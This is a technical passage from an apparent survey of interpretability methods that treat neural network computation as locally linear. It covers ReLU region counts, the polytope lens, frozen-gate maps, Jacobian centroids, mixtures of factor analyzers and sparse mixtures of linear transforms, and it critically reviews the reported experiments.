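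These numbers are small only compared with the theoretical maximum. The number of inputs, n, appears as an exponent, and a language model's layers have thousands of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick also give the standard formula for a single hidden layer with weights in no special arrangement, which yields about 10^4,000 regions for a ReLU MLP with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 units. The tokens in a training set of ten trillion (10^13) could fall in only a tiny fraction of those regions.

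*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), an early proposal to explain networks region by region, points out that some inputs must share a region because there are infinitely many possible inputs but only finitely many patterns. This guarantee has no practical value when there are 10^4,000 regions. Two inputs share a region only if every unit is in the same state for both. If each unit's state differed for only one pair of inputs in a thousand, independently of the other units, about one pair in 13 million would match on all 16,384 units in a layer. Real units are not independent, so the true figure for one layer is probably higher, but a model has dozens of layers and the inputs must match in all of them.

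Hanin and Rolnick's measurements on MNIST also suggest that sharing is rare. During training, the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary stayed between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. With 200 units, this is less than 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white moves an image a distance of 1, which is enough to cross many boundaries.

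Researchers therefore have to group the regions before they can explain anything, as Cheng and colleagues did. The low region counts on lines and slices give some reason to think such grouping is possible. If activations for a concept lie along a curve, as those for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, an input moving along the curve should cross roughly as many regions as there are units, and each crossing should change the linear map by one rank-one piece.

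### Grouping regions by meaning

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed such a grouping in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They began with a problem for the view that features are directions. In a purely linear network, scaling up an activation scales up the outputs and leaves the predicted class unchanged. But when they scaled up an activation for a picture of a cougar in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the prediction changed to a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over a certain range, and we cannot work out that range from the direction alone.

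They suggested that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and that the boundaries between regions determine where a direction is valid. They gave each region a *spline code* that records the units that are on, and measured how different two regions are by counting the units on which their codes differ.

Black and colleagues clustered activations, and separately spline codes, from InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. This is weaker evidence for regions than it may seem. Clustering activations doesn't use the network's linear maps, and although spline codes depend on the unit boundaries, even randomly placed boundaries would give similar codes to nearby activations. They also used a standard factorisation method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2's smallest version, and these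 mostly had single meanings too. They concluded that some directions are meaningful across all of that layer's regions, which is what supporters of sparse features would expect.

The second test, which was more specific to regions, measured the density of boundaries between pairs of images in InceptionV1. Density was the number of units on which the two images' codes differed, divided by the distance between their activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent from an untrained network. This is the study's best evidence that training places boundaries where meanings change.

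Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. The results were mixed. They found a dense band about halfway between the activation and zero, again only in trained networks. But when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. At best, the boundaries set a lower limit on the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

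Black and colleagues acknowledge that putting each activation in one cluster is equivalent to using a sparse dictionary in which only one feature can be active. A cluster for "angry email in Spanish" does not break down into anger, email and Spanish. Black and colleagues suggested looking for sparse combinations in the spline codes instead, but were unsure whether the benefits of regions justified the added difficulty. Other researchers have since tried learning the groups directly from activations, without using unit boundaries.

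### What frozen gates can show

The frozen maps that Golden computed, described earlier, work for current language models because they need no regions. We can see from Swish, one of the smooth functions involved, why such a map reproduces the model's output so closely:

swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

The sigmoid's value, a number between 0 and 1, acts as the gate. Freezing it at its current value leaves x multiplied by a constant, and the result still equals swish(x) because no values have changed. The same is true for the whole model. The remaining error comes from rounding and grew to about one part in a thousand when Golden used 16-bit numbers.

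Reproducing one output is also a very weak requirement for a matrix. For any input x other than zero and any output y, the matrix

A = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

satisfies A · x = y exactly. Here y xᵀ is the table of every number in y multiplied by every number in x. We can then add any matrix that sends x to zero and still get the right answer. If x and y each have d numbers, A has d² entries and the equation A · x = y imposes only d conditions, so almost all of A is free to vary. Golden's matrix has a better claim to attention than an arbitrary one, because it comes from the model's own weights and gates, but the small reconstruction error doesn't provide that claim.

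A more demanding test is whether the map predicts how the output changes when the input changes. For swish at x = −2, the gate is about 0.119 and the output is about −0.238. If x rises by 0.1, the frozen map predicts that the output will rise by 0.012. The output instead falls by 0.009, because the gate's value also rises and multiplies a negative input. The ordinary Jacobian includes the change in the gate, so it correctly predicts the fall.

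Golden acknowledges this limitation, saying that the frozen map becomes extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are separate tokens that can't move gradually. But people usually want to know what would happen if a word were different, and replacing a word moves the input a long way and requires a new frozen map. A ReLU network without constants is a much better case, because the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output and remains valid throughout the region.

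The content of the frozen maps is more informative. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, ranked by strength. Golden found that a few pairs accounted for most of each map. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest input directions were close to the tokens "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the strongest output directions were close to "most" and "one". Some of this was bound to happen, because a matrix with only a few strong output directions has to produce the right answer by combining them. The intermediate layers are more interesting. In Llama 3.1 8B, their main directions changed from general words about bridges to places around San Francisco before the model predicted "Golden".

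Golden also applied the frozen map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer to unrelated prompts, mixing its output into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, given a sentence about a trip to Arizona, produced text about a nonexistent Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden describes these as pilot results and gives one example for each of three models. A map with a few strong output directions related to the bridge would push nearly any activation towards it, and adding a single fixed direction might do the same.

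### Summarising a local map as one vector

A full Jacobian is too large to compute and store for millions of inputs. Walker and colleagues propose keeping only its centroid, which is

μ = Jᵀ1

where J is the Jacobian of some part of the network and 1 is a list of ones. Each number in μ is the sum of one column of J. For a single ReLU layer, this gives the sum of the active units' weights, as in the spline formula. It also has a simple meaning for any differentiable network: it shows how the *total* of all the outputs would change if each input changed slightly. In image classifiers, plotting the centroid as a picture highlights edges and other details that affect the output.

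They hypothesize that a network's features are directions in the space of centroids. This combines the two explanations, because they search for sparse features in local maps. They argue that a centroid, unlike an activation, depends on what the network does next.

They tested this by colouring the images in FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, with ten colours. They varied the correlation between colour and garment over six levels, from versions where the colour was random to versions where it helped to identify the garment, and trained five networks at each level. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the colour. Probes on the activations could do so even when the colour was random, but probes on the centroids succeeded only to the extent that the colour was relevant to the task. This is good evidence that centroids reflect what the network uses,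 although a probe on activations is only meant to show what information is present.

One experiment compared sparse autoencoders trained on centroids with ones trained on activations from the last MLP in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. The centroid features were better for classifying new images, and more of them were active on those images. They were also more similar to the centroid features from the newer DINOv3, while many activation features had a similarity of only about 0.4 between the two models. This second result is harder to interpret because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, so the high similarity might come from a component that all centroids share.

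In GPT-2 Large, researchers measured how much the centroid changed when they altered each neuron. They used a prompt about picking a pear and then an apple, where the next word should be "an". Others had previously found a neuron in layer 31 that promotes this word. By centroid change, it ranked at about the 99.8th percentile of the 5,120 neurons in its layer, so the method could have narrowed a search of that layer to about ten candidates. We can't tell from one known neuron how often the method would miss important neurons or pick out irrelevant ones.

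The last experiment used Llama-3.1-8B. Walker and colleagues trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely pieces of text, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes on centroids did better than probes on activations. They interpret this as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. A simpler explanation is that true statements are often more plausible, and centroids measure plausibility well. Centroids also took longer to extract than activations, at 2,329 seconds against 470, although for DINO the difference was only about a second.

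A centroid leaves out most of a local map. Consider two maps on pairs of numbers:

| Map | Matrix rows | Output for (5, 2) | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the numbers alone | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
| swap the numbers | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |

The maps differ but have the same centroid, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their total. Any reordering of a layer's outputs leaves its centroid unchanged. Two inputs with different centroids receive different maps, but two inputs with the same centroid may also receive different maps.

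The total of an MLP's outputs can also be irrelevant to the rest of a model. In GPT-2 it has no effect on later layers, because the model subtracts the average of an activation's numbers before any later layer uses them. But the centroid measures only how that total responds to the input. A neuron with a large effect on the total may often matter in other ways too, which could explain the result for "an". Replacing the list of ones with a direction that later layers respond to would be safer, but researchers would then have to choose the direction for each question.

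### Whether local maps are alike across inputs

If a layer has a few regimes, its Jacobians should form groups, similar within each group and different between groups. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They wanted to steer models with one precomputed linear map per layer, which works only if the Jacobians for different inputs are similar.

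Skifstad and colleagues took 50 Jacobians from each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared every pair. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how closely the strongest output directions of the two matrices matched, and used random matrices as a baseline for chance similarity. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, "cloud", the similarity was more consistent, at around 0.5 in the middle layers. They report the same general pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models.

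One weakness of the score as a test for regimes is that it ignores the input directions, so two maps score 1 even if they send different information to the same outputs. For example, one map could copy the first number of an activation to the first output, and another could copy the second number there. They depend on entirely different inputs, but they would get the same score as two identical maps.

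The Jacobians also cover a whole transformer block, including the step that adds the block's input to its output, so they all contain the same identity matrix, whatever the attention and MLP do. This makes the Jacobians more alike than the computations researchers want to explain. It can't account for all of the similarity, though, because the identity scales every direction equally, and these Jacobians had a few directions that stood out sharply.

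In the early and late layers, the results favour one nearly global map over a few regimes. Unrelated prompts already have similar Jacobians there, so dividing them into groups would add little. Ayonrinde and Lindsey merged their clusters into one map, which also supports this view. A nearly global map also helps the case for sparse features, because a direction can have the same effect across prompts only if later layers process it roughly the same way.

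The middle layers are more compatible with regimes. Skifstad and colleagues also compared prompts containing computer code, prompts in Japanese, and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Jacobians were more alike within each set than between sets, as expected if regimes exist, though they were still somewhat alike between sets. But the researchers chose the sets in advance, and maps that changed gradually from one subject to another, with no natural boundaries, would give the same result. Even among prompts about clouds, the score in the middle layers was about 0.5, so one map per subject would miss much of what distinguishes one input from the next.

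## The case for regions learned from activations

Skifstad and colleagues chose their groups of prompts in advance. Researchers can instead find groups by fitting a *mixture model* to a large set of activations. This requires neither unit boundaries nor Jacobians, so it also works for models with smooth gates. The version now used for language models is the *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which describes activations as clouds, each with its own centre and a few directions in which it spreads most.

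### How the mixture works

An MFA is a recipe for generating activations at random. First pick a component, k, which has probability π_k. Then draw a short list of numbers, z, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the component's centre, and the columns of the matrix W_k are the directions in which its cloud spreads. The noise is independent for each number in x, with variances given by a diagonal matrix Ψ. The component's *covariance*, which describes how the numbers in x vary together, is therefore

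C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves leaves C_k unchanged, so only the space they span has a definite meaning.

Storing a few directions takes much less space than storing an unrestricted covariance matrix. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix would have about 8.4 million distinct entries, while ten directions take 40,960 numbers.

To analyse a real activation, we run the recipe backwards and ask which component is likely to have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the *responsibility* of component k:

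r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / the sum over all components j of π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

N(x; μ, C) is the height of the Gaussian cloud at x, which is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)) / √(det C)

The responsibilities add up to 1. A component's region is the set of activations for which it has the highest responsibility.

For example, a two-dimensional mixture might have two equally common components, each with one direction and a noise variance of 1 in both coordinates. The first component is stretched horizontally and the second vertically. We want each component's responsibility for the point x = (3, 1).

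| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Direction | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Variance in each coordinate | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| x minus the centre | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Squared distance, scaled by the variances | 9/5 + 1/1 = 2.8 | 4/1 + 1/5 = 4.2 |
| exp(−half of that) | 0.247 | 0.122 |
| Responsibility | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The point is closer to the second centre in ordinary distance, but the first component is twice as likely to have produced it because its cloud extends in the point's direction. The rest of the formula cancels because the two determinants are equal. If the second component were four times as common as the first, the responsibilities would be about 0.33 and 0.67.

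The next step is to split the activation into a centre and a local offset. The best estimate of z under component k is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

For component 1 this gives 2 × 3 / (1 + 4) = 1.2, so the offset W_1 ẑ_1 is (2.4, 0). The point is then described as the centre (0, 0) plus 2.4 to the right, and the remaining (0.6, 1) counts as noise.

With thousands of dimensions, responsibilities are rarely shared this evenly. The two exponents in the example differ by 0.7. With a hundred independent pairs of coordinates like this one, they would differ by 70, making the first component about 10^30 times as likely as the second. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, expect little uncertainty about the component in high dimensions, and use only the most likely one for each data point. In practice, an MFA therefore assigns nearly every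 activation to a single region.

Factor analysis comes from psychology, where researchers used it to explain many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. Hinton, Dayan and Revow combined several factor analyzers into a mixture to recognise handwritten digits. *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996) then gave an exact procedure for fitting such a mixture. It alternates between computing the responsibilities and offsets for every data point and solving linear equations for the centres, directions, noise and probabilities that best fit them. The user had to choose the number of components, but *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (Ghahramani and Beal) later proposed a way to infer it from the data. Tang and colleagues point out that a mixture can approximate a curved surface with flat patches, but they found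 that adding components quickly led to overfitting on high-dimensional data.

### What the regions contain

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models, for the first time as far as they know. They trained 12 MFAs on residual stream activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, taken from layers about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each layer they trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, with ten directions per component. Each version learned from 100 million activations, produced by running the model on text from The Pile, a public collection. They placed the initial centres with k-means, a standard clustering method, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

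Some of the resulting regions are *narrow*, covering a single token or a fixed phrase, and others are *broad*, covering a theme. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes the model more likely to produce words such as "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship". The region's local directions separate sports leagues from commissions and congresses. One broad region covers genres of fiction, and its directions separate fantasy, television series and spy stories.

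Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a sample of regions by reading 25 passages from each. On a smaller sample, its labels matched those of three people perfectly. Directions within regions were harder to classify as being about meaning or form, and people agreed only modestly with one another. In Gemma, a larger share of regions were narrow when more components were added, but in Llama most regions remained broad even with 32,000 components. The method thus finds different kinds of regions in different models, which is some reason to think that the regions reflect the models.

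A single region often covers only part of a concept. In Llama, for example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a neighbourhood of emotions. To measure how often this happens, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the 8,000-component MFAs and asked GPT-5-mini whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. The researchers suggest that adding components mainly splits broad concepts into more regions. Sparse autoencoders split features similarly, so learning regions from activations doesn't remove the dependence on dictionary size.

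We can also write an MFA as a dictionary. Each component becomes a block containing its centre and its directions, so 8,000 components with ten directions each give 88,000 entries. Normally only one block is active. The block dictionaries of Fel and colleagues differ mainly in that they can add several blocks together, which is why they did better than an MFA on data built as sums.

### How accurate the descriptions are

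A centre and ten local coordinates describe an activation briefly but leave out a lot. Shafran and colleagues compared the mean squared error of their MFAs on 10 million activations from Wikipedia with that of publicly available SAEs and of k-means, which replaces each activation with its nearest centre. The errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
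|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error in all settings, but their figures show two exceptions. The MFAs had much lower error in Llama's layer 8, and the largest MFA had slightly lower error in Gemma's layer 18. The local directions help, since k-means, which lacks them, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA of the same size.

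*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives further evidence of local structure in GPT-2. It divided activations from layer 7 into 256 clusters and found the 16 main directions of variation in each. These local directions captured 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for the 256 main directions of the whole set. But each reconstruction could combine directions from as many as 16 clusters, so the result is weaker support for assigning each activation to a single region.

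An MFA also has a problem with unusual inputs. If an activation lies far from the training data, the MFA still assigns it to some region, even if the fit is poor. A sum of features might represent the activation better if the input is a new combination of familiar parts.

### Interpretability scores

Shafran and colleagues report that people can understand much more of an MFA's description of an activation than of an SAE's. Their *interpretability fraction* is the total length of the interpretable parts of a description divided by the total length of all its parts. For an MFA, the parts are the centre and the offset. For an SAE, they are the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Over 50 activations for each method, the fraction averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

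The two methods were judged differently. For an SAE, a language model read an existing description of each feature and decided whether it was relevant to the token in its context. An MFA's offset had no existing description. Graduate students looked at the ten activations with the most similar local coordinates and the ten with the least similar, and judged whether a concept present in both the original activation and the first ten was missing or weaker in the other ten. An SAE feature could therefore fail because its automatic description was poor, a problem that did not apply to offsets.

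The number and length of the parts also favour MFAs. If a centre is three times as long as its offset, accepting every centre and rejecting every offset would give a score of 0.75. Part of a centre's length comes from the average that all activations share. An SAE can store this average in its constant term, which the score ignores.

These problems make the size of the gap hard to trust, but having only two parts to read is still an advantage. About 75% of the SAEs' active features had no clear connection to the context, so a reader has to work out which ones matter. However, a region's label may combine several facts that an SAE would list separately.

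### Locating a variable

A more demanding test is whether a method can find the part of an activation that the model uses for a particular purpose. Shafran and colleagues tested this on two tasks from an existing benchmark. In RAVEL, the variable to find is a fact about a place, such as its continent. In the multiple-choice task, it is the position of the correct answer in the list of options. For each method, they selected the parts of the activation that seemed to hold the variable, changed them, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

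In the table, MFA and SAE use labelled examples only to select from parts they have already found. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) similarly selects from the activation's own coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn new directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the main directions of variation in the whole set of activations. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
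|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
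| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFAs outperformed the SAEs on all eight tests. DAS was usually better still, and its lead was largest on answer position.

Regions may not be the reason for the MFAs' lead. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller MFAs than those described above, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They trained them on the benchmark's own training data, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose. They also fitted a single factor analyzer, which has no separate regions, to the same data. It matched the MFA on RAVEL, so dividing the activations into regions made no difference there. Training on the benchmark's data could account for much of the lead over SAEs.

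On multiple choice, the single factor analyzer scored only about 35% in both models. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need local structure. The PCA results count against this conclusion, because PCA also uses one set of directions for every input and scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama. The single factor analyzer probably scored low because it had too few directions, at most 50, the same number as one component of the MFA.

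Another experiment, on Gemma, separated the centres from the offsets. With the centres alone, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. Plausibly, places on different continents fall in different regions, whereas multiple-choice questions look much the same whichever option is correct. Anyone who recorded only an activation's region would miss variables like the correct option.

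### Steering towards a region

Steering with a sparse feature usually means adding its direction to the activation. A centre is a location, so Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way there instead:

new activation = (1 − α) x + α μ_k

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. They sampled 250 centres or features per layer and had the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. They combined the two ratings and kept the best result over a range of steering strengths.

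In Gemma, the median score for MFAs was about twice that for SAEs. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8, where the MFAs did less well. MFAs did better on the concept and slightly worse on fluency. Prompting the model to discuss the concept scored higher than both methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples.

How the activation is moved matters as well as the target. In a preliminary trial on Gemma's layer 18, the largest MFA averaged 0.24 out of a possible 2 when the activation was moved towards a centre, and 0.124 when the centre was added as if it were a direction. SAE features averaged 0.195 when added and 0.177 when the activation was moved towards them. So the MFA scored higher than SAE features only when the activation was moved towards a centre, and all the scores in this trial were low.

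### Results on MAxBench

In the steering test, the intended concept was a description of whatever the region contained. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, started with the concept instead. They tested whether ten methods could find the part of activation space that represents each of six concepts with many members (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years). They sampled points from whatever a method found, moved activations towards those points, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. A high score requires the text to mention the concept, read fluently, follow the original instruction and cover the concept's variety, so mentioning lions every time would not score highly for "animals".

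| Model | MFA | SAE | One factor analyzer fitted to the concept | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 |

MFAs did better than SAEs on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones. For days of the week, the MFA scored 1.34 in Gemma-3-1B, compared with 0.61 for the SAE, but only 0.32 in Llama, where the SAE scored 1.40. The results also varied widely between concepts. When Appapogu and colleagues counted the animals in Llama's output that were not in their dataset, the MFA produced an average of 64, more than any other method. It produced four for countries and three for vehicles.

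The test put MFAs at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues trained MFAs with 9,000 components but used only one for each concept, the one that best distinguished examples of it from other text. They allowed an SAE up to 16 features. If a concept usually covers several neighbouring regions, as Shafran and colleagues found, one region may be too small. We would expect these uneven results if a single region fits some concepts but not others.

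The method in the third column effectively fits one MFA component directly to examples of the concept, and it beat the SAE on every model. This suggests that the idea of a local cloud is sound even where the MFA fails. However, someone has to supply the examples for this method, whereas an MFA learns its regions without information about which concepts people will ask about.

Much of the benefit comes from sampling around the average activation for a concept instead of around zero, as the SAE method did. Methods that sampled around the average consistently beat versions of the same methods that sampled around zero. In Gemma-3-1B, sampling in random directions around the average scored 1.39, almost the same as the MFA. It scored only 0.31 to 0.63 in the other three models, so the directions also matter there.

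### Where activations lie and what the next layer does

An MFA describes where activations lie. Fitting one requires only the activations, not the weights of the layer that takes them as input, so replacing that layer would leave the regions unchanged.

The steering and localisation results do involve later layers, since moving an activation changes the model's output. But activations can form separate clouds without later layers applying a different linear map to each one. Even if the next layer applied one matrix to every activation, moving an activation from a weather region to a football region would change the output.

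These results therefore support only regimes of representation. Evidence for regimes of computation would require modeling the layer's outputs as well as its inputs, as a mixture of linear maps does. A useful test would be to compute the layer's Jacobian at many activations in each MFA region and check whether the Jacobians are more alike within regions than between them.

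## The case for replacing layers with a mixture of linear maps

Researchers can describe what a layer computes by training a replacement for it built from linear maps, instead of from single directions as in a transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues call their version a *sparse mixture of linear transforms* (MOLT), and found that it reproduced a layer of a language model more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. This is the strongest result in favour of linear maps as units of computation, but it depends on counting each linear map as one feature.

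### How a MOLT works

A MOLT takes an MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

f(x) = the sum over all transforms t of g_t(x) · U_t V_t x

g_t(x) = φ(e_t · x − b_t)

The gate g_t works like a transcoder feature, with a direction e_t, a threshold b_t and a function φ, such as ReLU, that gives zero on most inputs. But an active transcoder feature always adds the same direction to the output, while an active transform multiplies the whole input by a matrix, so what it adds also depends on the rest of x. To save space, the matrix is a product of two smaller ones. V_t reduces x to r numbers and U_t expands them into a full-length vector, which limits the transform's rank to r.

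Barez and colleagues use modular addition to show why a MOLT might suit some computations. Suppose a model places the last digit of a number on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. Adding 9 then means rotating the circle by 324 degrees, whatever the first number's last digit is. A MOLT could have one transform for "add 9", with a gate that opens when the second number ends in 9, and nine similar transforms for the other digits. A rotation in a plane has rank 2, so the ten transforms and their gates need about a quarter as many parameters as a lookup table of 100 features.

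Training a MOLT minimises the error in its output plus a sparsity penalty, which in its simplest form is

the sum over all transforms t of g_t(x) · ‖U_t V_t‖_F

The *Frobenius norm*, ‖ ‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It plays the same role that the length of the decoder direction plays in an SAE's penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results by using transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. This mix worked better than transforms of a single rank with the same total number of parameters.

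One such set contains 31 transforms in five levels. The ranks at each level add up to 512, so the total rank is 2,560. If activations have d dimensions, each unit of rank uses 2d parameters, d in U_t and d in V_t. A transcoder feature also uses 2d, for its encoder and decoder directions. The 31 transforms therefore have about as many parameters as 2,560 transcoder features, and their gates add less than 1%.

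### A transform is not strictly linear

The gate's strength varies with the input, so a transform is linear only if we freeze its gate. Write M for the matrix U_t V_t and suppose the gate uses ReLU. Where the gate is open, differentiating the term g(x) · M x gives

Jacobian = g(x) · M + (M x) eᵀ

The second part has rank one and comes from the change in the gate. It can only move the output along M x, which the transform can already produce. It therefore adds no new output directions, though it does change how the output responds to the input.

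For example, let M be a quarter turn, which sends (x1, x2) to (−x2, x1), and let the gate be relu(x1). For the input (2, 1), the gate is 2 and the output is 2 × (−1, 2) = (−2, 4). Doubling the input to (4, 2) also doubles the gate, so the output becomes (−8, 16). This is four times the original output, whereas a linear map would have doubled it.

If each gate were only off or on, its transform would be exactly linear on all inputs that turn the gate on. With graded gates, a transform behaves like a fixed linear map only among inputs that open its gate by similar amounts.

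### Results on two models

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same number of parameters for both. With each fourfold increase in compute, they doubled the number of parameters and training steps. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features.

At a given active count, the MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error, and even the smallest MOLTs did better than the largest transcoders. Those transcoders used 1,024 times as much compute as the smallest MOLTs, so they had 32 times as many parameters. The smallest MOLTs would have had about 3,800 transforms. The transcoders also seemed to be approaching a limit as they grew, while the MOLTs did not, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that poor tuning may have hurt the transcoders' performance.

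A replacement can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, as Olah showed with a toy transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared its Jacobian with the MLP's. They treated each Jacobian as one long list of entries and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. They ran this test on a smaller 18-layer model and had not yet repeated it on Haiku. MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same active count. The match worsened as transcoders got larger but was more stable for MOLTs.

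### How the active count limits a transcoder

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the Jacobian result to rank. Each active transcoder feature contributes a rank-one term to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with K active features has a Jacobian of rank at most K. The rank of a MOLT's Jacobian can be as high as the sum of the ranks of its active transforms.

The cost of this limit depends on how many directions the MLP's own Jacobian uses. If we split that Jacobian into pairs of input and output directions with strengths σ, as Golden did with frozen maps, the best possible match from a matrix of rank K keeps the K strongest pairs. Its cosine similarity with the original is

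√(the sum of σ² over the K strongest pairs / the sum of σ² over all pairs)

If an MLP's Jacobian had 1,000 equally strong pairs, a transcoder with 50 active features could score at most √(50/1,000), or about 0.22, while a single transform of rank 512 could score up to about 0.72. If 50 pairs held nearly all the strength, the transcoder's limit would be close to 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this ceiling for real models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They tested six of Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. They then kept the same number of the MLP's own neurons, the most active ones for each token. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to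 the ceiling.

These figures partly support Lindsey and colleagues' explanation. If the neurons scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 and the ceiling was not much higher, no transcoder with that active count could match the MLP's Jacobian closely. *Jacobian matching*, a remedy that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, penalises a transcoder when its derivatives differ from the original layer's. It might help a transcoder choose better directions, but it can't raise the ceiling. But the neurons had the same rank limit as the transcoders and still did better, so rank is not the transcoders' only problem.

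Part of the remaining problem seems to be that many transcoder features don't correspond to anything in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The other features together scored only about 0.05. On the same layer, the neuron copies' share of feature activity fell from 25% in a transcoder with 32,000 features to 13% in one with a million. This could be why Lindsey and colleagues' larger transcoders matched the Jacobian less well.

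### Counting a transform as one unit

The active count gives one transform the same weight as one feature, even though a transform may output hundreds of directions. Ten active features can output ten directions, while ten active transforms of the lowest rank can output 320. If transforms of every rank were equally likely to be active, ten could output about 830 on average. The true average is probably higher, because Lindsey and colleagues found that higher-rank transforms are active more often.

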